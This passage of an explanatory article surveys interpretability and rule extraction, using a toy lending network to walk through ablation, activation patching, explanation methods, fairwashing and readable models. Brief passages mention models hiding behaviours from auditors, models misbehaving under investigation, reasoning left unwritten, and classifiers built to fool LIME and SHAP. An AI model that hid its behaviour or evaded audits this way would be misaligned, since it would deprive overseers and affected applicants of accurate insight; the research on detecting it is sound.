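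The many narrow triggers fit the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described, but three details limit the comparison. Sovrano and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one number in the output of an MLP layer. That number combines the contributions of many hidden units, so Cammarata's figures do not apply to it. Sovrano's team also ablates neurons only while the model generates its answer, so they do not test what a neuron does while the model processes the problem. Finally, each rule predicts when removing a neuron changes an answer, which is different from describing how the model finds the answer.

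### How far this reaches in frontier models

No method yet produces a complete set of rules for a frontier model, the most capable kind. Attention rules come from GPT-2 small, D-RASP programs from transformers trained on one task, and MechaRule's results from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Work on neurons has covered the largest models, with Cammarata reporting similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, but labelling each neuron does not give the rule for a decision. The blogger testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the findings hold for models with unpublished designs, though some of the findings probably do.

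Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Full explanations have proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making progress. The need for quick answers has also grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about how it decides. The team also has to investigate cases in which models misbehaved, and these investigations often depend on finding what led to one particular action. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith described in *A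 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Partial knowledge of a model can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. An auditor could similarly use neurons to look for signs that a lender's language model reacts to an applicant's neighbourhood. If the auditor found a suspicious neuron, they could change only the address in a set of applications and see whether the decisions changed.

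## Testing whether the extracted rule is the one the network uses

An analyst might sum up the lending network as "approve if income is steady". This rule matches the network on every profile except 000 and 111. If 4 of the next 100 applicants have one of those profiles, the rule's fidelity on that group is 96%. But the rule ignores the postcode, the only difference between applicant 110, who gets the loan, and applicant 111, who does not.

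The average also doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose 10 of the 100 applicants live in flagged postcodes, and 3 of those 10 have the profile 111. The rule then matches the network for 70% of people in flagged postcodes and for 99% of everyone else. It would still pass a threshold set for the whole group, such as the 90% that Huang and colleagues set for their recovered programs.

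Two checks that need only queries to the network would reveal that an extracted rule omits an input the network uses. One is to report fidelity separately for each group, and the other is to change one input at a time for real applicants. Flagging the postcode of applicant 110 turns an approval into a refusal, which no rule without a postcode condition can reproduce. To learn how the network arrives at the refusal, an analyst has to intervene on its units.

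### Ablating a unit

Ablation means fixing a unit's value and checking which decisions change. Unit h1 has a neat label, "steady income and no default", but setting it to 0 changes no decision, since applicants 100 and 101 still have a score of 0.5. Setting h2 to 0 makes the network approve everyone.

Clear labels can mislead in language models too. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge whether factual statements were true, and identified units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the other units, with equally readable labels, had no effect, and some pushed against the correct answer.

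The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Common choices are zero, the unit's average, and its value on another input. For h2, the average over the eight profiles is 0.625.

| Value given to h2 | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 001, 010, 011 and 111 become approvals |
| 0.625 (the average) | 000 and 110 become refusals |
| 1 (from applicant 001) | 000 and 110 become refusals |
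| 2 (from applicant 011) | 000, 100, 101 and 110 become refusals |

Setting h2 to the same value for everyone is a different experiment for different applicants, and setting it to zero affects entirely different people than setting it to its average. Zero is not a neutral value, because h2 is already zero for every approved applicant. Ahmad and colleagues make this precise with a scale for pairs of inputs that lead to opposite answers. A dose of +1 is the unit's own value, −1 is its value on the partner input, and 0 is halfway between. For the pair 110 and 111, setting h2 to zero is a dose of +1 for applicant 110, which changes nothing, and −1 for applicant 111, which gives h2 the value it has for 110. Setting h2 to its average is a dose of −0.25 for 110 and +0.25 for 111.

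The choice of replacement values matters even more when an analyst keeps a few components and replaces all the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the same few components preserved a language model's prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were set to zero, but in only 3% when the rest were given values from other inputs. The rate was higher with zeros partly because zeroing also removed components that worked against the prediction.

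### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a replacement value from a chosen second input, so that the analyst controls what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect but lead to different outputs, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the first input and save its internal values.
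3. Run it on the second input, but overwrite one component with its saved value.
4. Check how far the output moves towards the first answer, and repeat for other components.

Applicants 110 and 111 differ only in postcode. Unit h1 is 0 for both, so patching it changes nothing. Copying the value of h2 from 111 into the run on 110 changes the score from 0.5 to −1.5, which means a refusal. For this pair, the whole effect of the postcode passes through h2.

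Patching a component's value from an approved applicant's run into a refused applicant's run tests whether the component is sufficient for approval. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary to keep the approval. The two tests can give different results, as they do for applicants 100 (approved, with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0) and 001 (refused, with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1). Copying either h1 or h2 from 100's run into 001's gives a score of 0.5, so 001 is approved. Copying either value from 001's run into 100's also gives 0.5, so 100 stays approved. Each unit is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and an analyst who tested only for necessity, one unit at a time, would conclude that neither matters.

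Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. In an AND gate, where both components must have the right value, testing for necessity identifies both, but testing for sufficiency identifies neither by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers who patch a component, see the output change and call that component "the mechanism", because the experiment doesn't show that the component is necessary or that it is the only one.

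Patching can also put a network into a state it never otherwise reaches. No applicant has both h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, yet two of the four patches above create that combination. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input make language models behave abnormally, and suggests that this may make the resulting interpretations unreliable.

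### Backup components

In the run on applicant 100, h1 made up for the damage to h2. A well-studied case in GPT-2 small works similarly. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help write that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. When the researchers removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

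Their method finds backups by ablating each candidate twice:

growth = (effect of removing it after the main components) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

For applicant 100, removing h1 from the intact network changes nothing. Once h2 is 1, removing h1 turns the approval into a refusal, so h1's effect has grown. In GPT-2 small, the method had a 94% chance of ranking a known backup head above another head, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the 94% result was not merely due to damage to the model.

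Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups wake up when something breaks. They argue that these components already push against the main ones in the intact model, and that removing the main ones relieves the pressure. On their scale, a component's contribution to the verdict is a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

A negative γ means the component works against the main signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Under either explanation, a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

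### Controls and held-out interventions

A large effect can mislead as well, because removing almost any large set of components harms a model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit, meaning a set of components that supports a behaviour, with a random set of the same size and make-up:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

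If a model's accuracy is 90%, and falls to 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.44. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples per task, and measured accuracy on 200 others. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers usually passed this test. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks (5.4 points with a second extraction method), because those circuits contained parts that the model needs for nearly everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

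An explanation can also fit the experiments that produced it and fail on others. Researchers can test for this by leaving the explanation unchanged, using it to predict the outcomes of new interventions, and only then running them. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then ran doses of +½ and −½. The lines predicted these results with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This was a fairly easy test because the new doses lay between the old ones, and the straight line no longer held beyond a full swap. Sovrano and colleagues used new inputs in the same way to test whether MechaRule's rules predict which answers an ablation changes.

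### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation may get perfect results. In the lending network, h1 and h2 together reproduce every decision, and so does h2 without h1. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network to find out whether such explanations are identifiable.

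Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is true (XOR). The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data without the rest of the network. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit to read the units as logical steps such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 in total.

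The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. The condition can be computed, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They searched the network for units that could hold the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. They then swapped the value of a step in the algorithm, made the matching swap in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different placements of their steps in the network.

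Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem. The count includes the same algorithm placed in different units, which some readers would not call a different explanation. All the fully searched networks were tiny, but the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s also contained 3,209 valid circuits.

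Researchers dispute whether such differences matter in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. On this evidence, the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism.

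In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran one software library on the task with Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of defensible settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. He turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in GPT-2 small the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. The circuits also got different examples right, so they were not interchangeable. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. With size held constant and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information, but two competent analysts could still report contradictory findings. The study covers one model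 and one task.

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or let someone control it, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues for judging a description by the understanding, prediction and intervention it supports. This is persuasive for some purposes. For example, a lender who wants to stop postcodes from causing refusals can use any description that correctly predicts the effect of a change to the network. An auditor who wants to certify that postcodes have no influence needs a more complete explanation because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others. A partial explanation can therefore prove that postcodes affect decisions, but it cannot rule out their influence.

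*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting every explanation that passes, rather than one chosen arbitrarily. Its title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard analysis found responses to pictures of people. The equivalent check for a network is to run the same analysis on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because the finding would be stronger in the trained network than in all twenty by luck at most 1 time in 21. Better measures of how closely interventions on an explanation match interventions on the system may also help. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compared such measures, and one passed every contrastive test on every class of system.

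### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute

Many tools ignore the network's units and explain one decision at a time from its outputs. For applicant 111, we can work out the results of three of the best-known tools by hand, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0 and treating all eight profiles as equally common.

LIME generates variations on the applicant, runs the network on them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the network's outputs, counting variations closer to the applicant more heavily. If all eight profiles count equally, the fitted weights are +0.5 for a steady income, −0.5 for a past default and −0.5 for a flagged postcode.

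SHAP divides the gap between this applicant's outcome and the average outcome among the inputs. It reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, tracks how the average approval rate changes, and averages over every order of revealing them:

Φj = Σ w(J) · (v(J and j) − v(J)), where w(J) = |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d!

Here d is the number of inputs, J is a set of inputs already revealed, and v(J) is the average output with those inputs fixed and the others drawn from the population. Revealing the postcode first lowers the approval rate from 50% to 25%. Revealing it after income lowers the rate from 75% to 50%, after the default from 25% to 0%, and after both from 50% to 0%. Weighting these four changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives the postcode −1/3. The default also gets −1/3 and income gets +1/6, so the three values add up to the gap of −1/2. SHAP gives income half as much weight as the postcode,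 whereas LIME's fit gave them equal weight for the same refusal by the same network.

Anchors searches for a condition under which people nearly always get the same decision as the applicant. The condition's precision is the share of people meeting it who get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all people who meet it. "Flagged postcode" has a precision of 75% and a coverage of 50%. Adding "past default" raises the precision to 100% but lowers the coverage to 25%.

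### When such an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what someone can safely conclude from an explanation beyond the decision itself. If the lender either accepts or refuses each of eight applicant profiles, it could follow any of 2⁸ = 256 decision rules. Knowing that it refused applicant 111 leaves 128. From the anchor with 100% precision, we also learn that the lender refuses 011, which leaves 64 and so excludes some ways the lender could treat other applicants.

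The general definition compares the set of functions that fit the decision with the subset that also fits the explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, there is a positive chance that some function in the full set produces outputs that no function in the subset can match. Excluding a few functions is not enough if the remaining ones can still produce every pattern of outputs.

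The definition depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. One theorem shows that SHAP values are completely uninformative for decision trees over continuous inputs, such as exact incomes, if the tree can have any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each person in the sample in a tiny region that contains none of those values, and give these people any outputs without changing the applicant's SHAP values. With a known limit on depth, the tree can't have enough regions to do this, and SHAP becomes informative.

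The same contrast holds for other methods. A gradient explanation measures how steeply the output changes with each input, and a counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have reversed the decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | both the steepness and how fast it changes have limits |
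| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchors | a tree of any depth, with precision between 0% and 100% | the tree's depth has a limit, or precision is exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function, if a nearer counterfactual may exist | the tree's depth has a limit, or no nearer counterfactual exists |

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although for Anchors the proof requires conditions that do not overlap. In practice, search programs rarely guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one. An applicant could draw firm conclusions about other cases only if the lender supplied something extra, such as a proven limit on the model's complexity.

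These results cover only conclusions that are certain. Günther and colleagues leave open what someone could infer with high probability. The results also apply to tables of data rather than text. Uninformative explanations can still suggest where a programmer should look for a bug, but they are weak grounds for demanding that a lender reverse a decision.

### Explanations that hide a bias

The theorems hold even if the lender is honest, and a dishonest lender can exploit the same freedom. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real applicant, and the model can behave differently on them than it does on people. In 2020, Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers that decided real cases by a protected trait such as race, while LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless features.

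A summary of the whole model can mislead too. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair model through a surrogate that matches it closely but looks fairer. A lender whose model also uses postcode could do this by publishing the rule "approve if income is steady" and truthfully reporting its fidelity of 96%, without mentioning postcode.

Later work suggests that explanations alone will seldom expose the deception. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who checks many decisions and their explanations for contradictions. When the model uses many inputs, this can take an enormous number of queries, because each explanation covers so few people that two explanations rarely overlap. An auditor does better to test the model directly, using realistic applicants and the version that decides real cases.

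### An order for the checks

The checks that take the least work come first. An outside auditor who can only query the network can do just the first two, because the others require access to its units.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Measure fidelity on new cases, separately for each group | A rule that fits the average applicant but fails for a minority |
| Change one input at a time in realistic cases | A rule that omits an input the decision depends on |
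| Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights | A finding that the method would produce from any network |
| Ablate the named units with several replacement values, and compare with random units | A unit with a neat label but no influence, or an effect that is only general damage |
| Ablate the remaining units again after removing the main ones | The mistake of dismissing a unit because a backup hid its effect |
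| Predict the results of new interventions before running them | An explanation that fits only the experiments behind it |
| Repeat the extraction with other defensible settings | A conclusion that depends on one analyst's choices |

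## Deploying the extracted rules in place of the network

A lender can also retire the network and decide by the extracted rule. The lender then has to ask whether the rule's decisions are good enough, and no longer whether the rule is faithful to the network. The rule "approve if income is steady" was a misleading description of the lending network, but it accurately describes the policy that replaces it. Under that policy, applicant 111, whom the network refuses, gets the loan, and applicant 000, whom the network approves, does not.

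### What to check before the switch

When a rule replaces the network, its accuracy on the real outcome matters more than its fidelity to the network. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 1,000 past borrowers, and the rule is right in 25 of those cases and the network in 35. The rule's accuracy is then 1 percentage point lower. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the lender has little evidence that the rule is worse. The switch would still change the decision for 6% of people. Someone should read those 60 files and check whether one group loses out more often than others.

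Once a network has been choosing the borrowers, the lender has repayment records only for people who got a loan. If the extracted rule approves applicants whom the network refused, the lender can find out whether they would repay only by lending to some of them.

Lenders should test extracted rules separately on unusual applicants. The rules that Kodavanti and colleagues extracted mostly did better than their networks on patients with extreme measurements, but a case that matches none of those rules gets a default answer, usually the most common one in the data. A lender should count how many applicants would get the default answer.

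The lender must also decide who may edit the rule, since deleting a line of text is far easier than changing a network. Kodavanti and colleagues consider it an advantage that experts can edit rules, but leave a system for managing the edits to future work. Every edit creates a new model, so the lender must repeat the checks on accuracy and disagreement.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

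Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case against keeping an opaque model and attaching an explanation. The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation fitted to a black box cannot match it everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box.
2. If an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases and nobody knows which, nobody can rely on it in any particular case.
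3. Even an explanation that matches closely may use different inputs from the black box.
4. On tables of meaningful inputs, readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start, and considers a legal ban on black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

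The first premise does not cover every case. The two-of-three rule matches the lending network on all eight profiles, so the lender can use the rule instead, as Rudin recommends for such cases. But an exact match need not be readable. Lal and Mithal's exact list for predicting income had 12,802 rules, so it could replace its network without making the decisions any clearer. An explanation can also be incomplete and still true. "The lender approves anyone with a steady income and no past default" covers only two of the eight profiles, but it is correct for both, and an analyst can prove it from the weights. The premise applies to surrogates that imitate a whole model, but less to limited statements like this one.

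Rudin's example for the third premise is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs that correlate with race. This objection applies even when the outputs match perfectly, as the printed table of the lending network's decisions showed.

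For the fourth premise, Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 answers per person. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error.

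However, the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand. A 2018 contest on credit scoring is closer to the lender's problem. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but readable models predicted defaults just as well, and one won a prize.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. Predictive multiplicity means that many models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture about typical data. Even if it holds, the readable model would match the network only in accuracy, so it may still decide some people's cases differently.

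### Where readable models fall short

Rules need meaningful conditions, and a single pixel or letter has no meaning by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, are competitive with networks on tables, especially small ones. But decision trees cannot outperform networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables, but they add up many trees and are harder to read than a single tree. A lender may therefore not need a network, but may still lose some accuracy by insisting on a short rule.

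Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images, and points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training examples, such as a typical sparrow's throat. These were about as accurate as the networks they came from. The comparisons themselves produce the answer, although a network still determines what counts as similar. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) review many such designs and warn that, without suitable constraints, the contributions they assign to inputs can be unstable or reflect spurious correlations.

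The other difficulty is length. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) observes that single rules are readable but a weighted combination of many is less transparent. Rudin answers that a refused applicant needs only one line of a long list. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred combinations, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments". Any one combination that the applicant meets fully justifies the refusal, regardless of the others.

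A lender can explain a decision to an applicant by showing one rule only if any single rule is enough to decide. In the rule sets of Kodavanti and colleagues, other rules can outvote the one shown. An auditor has to read the whole list either way. It is hard to say how much of a long list people can use, because the review *Symbols and Neurons* found few studies that test such explanations on human subjects.

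### What recent comparisons found

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of readable models so far. They tested nine methods on 137 tasks that require a number and seven methods on 79 tasks with a yes-or-no answer. A form of additive model and a search for a short mathematical formula performed best on the numerical tasks. On the yes-or-no tasks, which include decisions like the lender's, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would be best, so a lender has to try several. Methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train.

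The benchmark contains no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) makes that comparison for a network designed to be readable. The network was more accurate than the ordinary readable models on nearly all its datasets, which suggests that those models had missed something in the data. It matched or beat other neural networks on two datasets and was less accurate than the strongest on two others. Some of the figures for the other models come from papers with different training procedures, so small differences mean little. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, a plain linear model also explained clearly less of the costs than a network did. Rudin is right that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is not inevitable on tabular data, but a lender has to measure it on its own applicants.

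The lender can also keep the network for the hard cases only. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, train trees in which some branches end in a decision and others pass the case to a black box. A branch end with n past cases passes them on if

(black box's errors) + λ·n < (errors of the most common answer)

Here λ is the penalty for each case left unexplained. Suppose 100 past applicants reach the end of a branch, where the most common answer is wrong for 12 of them and the black box is wrong for 5. With λ = 0.05, passing them to the black box gives 5 errors plus a penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The total of 10 is less than 12, so the black box classifies cases that reach this point. With λ = 0.1, the total is 15, so the tree classifies them.

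Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of growing such trees on 15 real datasets, and the average error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The simplest way, growing an ordinary tree and then choosing which branch ends should pass their cases on, is therefore usually good enough. On photographs of birds, a tree at most eight questions deep was as accurate as a competing model that used a network of 60,000 weights for the final classification. The tree provided an explanation for 57% of the photographs and passed on the rest. Its questions were about traits of the bird that another model had already detected, so even those explanations don't cover the opaque step of detecting the traits.

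Under such a system, some applicants get a complete reason for the decision and others get only a black box's decision, but all of them can at least see from the tree which group they are in and why.

### Deleting the postcode

Suppose the lender has adopted the two-of-three rule and now wants to stop using postcodes. Removing the postcode condition leaves a steady income and no past default, and the lender must decide whether an applicant needs both or only one. The original rule approved four of the eight profiles. The new rule would approve six if it required at least one of the remaining conditions, and two if it required both.

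Agreement with the old decisions cannot determine which rule without postcodes the lender should use. The network treats 000 differently from 001, and 110 differently from 111, though each pair differs only in postcode. Any rule without postcodes must disagree with the network once in each pair, so its fidelity is at most 6/8. Four rules reach 6/8, because the lender could also drop a second condition.

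| Rule without postcodes | Profiles approved | Newly approved | Newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two | 6 | 001, 111 | none |
| Both | 2 | none | 000, 110 |
| Steady income only | 4 | 111 | 000 |
| No past default only | 4 | 001 | 110 |

Repayment records help only partly. If a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs 40, lending to people who meet exactly one condition is profitable only if more than 80% of them repay. The lender has records for 000 and 110, but none for 001 and 111 if the network has always refused them. Even with complete records, someone must decide how to weigh refusing a person who would have repaid against lending to a person who defaults. Setting the postcode's weight to 0 inside the network would produce the "at least one" rule without anyone having made that decision.

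Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage because experts can choose among equally accurate models. Here the choice determines who gets credit, so the lender should record it as a policy and give reasons for it. Removing the postcode also does not guarantee that neighbourhoods are treated equally, since income and past defaults may vary between them.

### Teaching people what a network has learned

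People can adopt what a network has learned without installing a rule in any program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

They looked for concepts as directions in the network's internal values. AlphaZero considers many continuations of a position and picks one. Write z⁺ for the internal values along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The method finds the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that, at every step t,

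v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

The direction v then represents something that the better plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, so it can miss concepts that don't.

Schut and colleagues then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. For the first, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and tested whether it improved on new ones. To ensure that this student had not already learned the concept, they required that it initially choose AlphaZero's move in less than 20% of the positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that could be reconstructed better from internal values in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

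Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen and later sacrificed the queen.

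Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The group was tiny, puzzles vary in difficulty, and the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers also trained the student network on random positions for comparison, but they had no comparison for the grandmasters. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Nobody gave the players a rule in words, and even the researchers found it hard to state what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Other chess networks may be no easier to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that one network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%.

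A written formula can be tested without the network. In 2021, Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with university mathematicians, trained a network to predict a hyperbolic knot's signature, a whole number that describes its topology, from measurements of its geometry. The network's gradients showed that its predictions depended most on three measurements. The mathematicians combined these into one quantity, the slope, and conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature has a limit that depends only on the knot's volume. The conjecture fitted several large datasets, but the team constructed knots that violate it. They added another geometric measurement to the formula and proved the new version for all hyperbolic knots.

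## Carrying learned rules into other networks and changing them

A lender who starts offering car loans may want to build on the existing network instead of training a new one, or to change one part of the network and keep the rest. The usual procedures for this differ in what they reuse and in the access they need.

| Procedure | What it reuses | Access needed | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
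| Fine-tuning: train further on new cases | All the old weights, as a starting point | The weights, or a provider's training service | Old shortcuts persist, or behaviour changes far from the new cases |
| Distillation: train a second network on the first one's outputs | The outputs only | Queries | The second network fails on inputs nobody queried, or acquires unwanted traits |
| Adding a stored direction | One difference between internal values, or between weights | Internal values or weights of a compatible model | Nothing happens, or the output breaks down at high strength |
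| Editing a located component | Everything except that component | Internal values or weights | The old behaviour returns under new wording, or unrelated answers change |

### Fine-tuning and inherited bias

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the weights of a trained network, called the pretrained network. Many teams train only a small correction to those weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the old weight matrix W0 stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A:

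W = W0 + (α/r)·B·A

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full correction has about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 correction has 65,536.

In 2022, Salman and colleagues showed that image networks could keep biases from pretraining even after fine-tuning on data free of those biases.

In language models, later training can also enlarge a small inherited bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Pretrained models showed small demographic effects. Ten pairs of models differed only in post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. In these pairs, post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty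 for disabled candidates. Models with post-training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-training also makes different models' biases more alike, so the same applicants can be at a disadvantage wherever they apply.

### KBANN: from rules to a network and back

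Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier introduced KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) in 1990. It turns rules that people wrote into a network's starting weights and trains the network on examples. A second program can then extract refined rules from the trained weights.

Suppose the loan officers' rule is "approve if there is a steady income and no past default". KBANN gives a weight of 4 to each condition that must hold and −4 to each that must not. It then sets the constant so that the sum is above 0 only if all conditions are met:

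z = 4·I − 4·D − 2

This is 2 for an applicant with a steady income and no default, and −2 or less for everyone else. The postcode starts with a weight near 0, so training can bring it in if the data favour it. Suppose training leads to

z = 4.3·I − 3.8·D − 3.9·P + 2.1

To read this unit, Towell and Shavlik's extraction method groups weights of similar size and replaces each with the group's average, here 4. The sum then depends only on how many of the three facts speak for the applicant:

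z = 4 × (number of facts in favour) − 5.9

It is above 0 when two or more facts hold, which is the two-of-three rule. The officers can now see that training added the postcode to their rule and changed it so that meeting any two conditions is enough.

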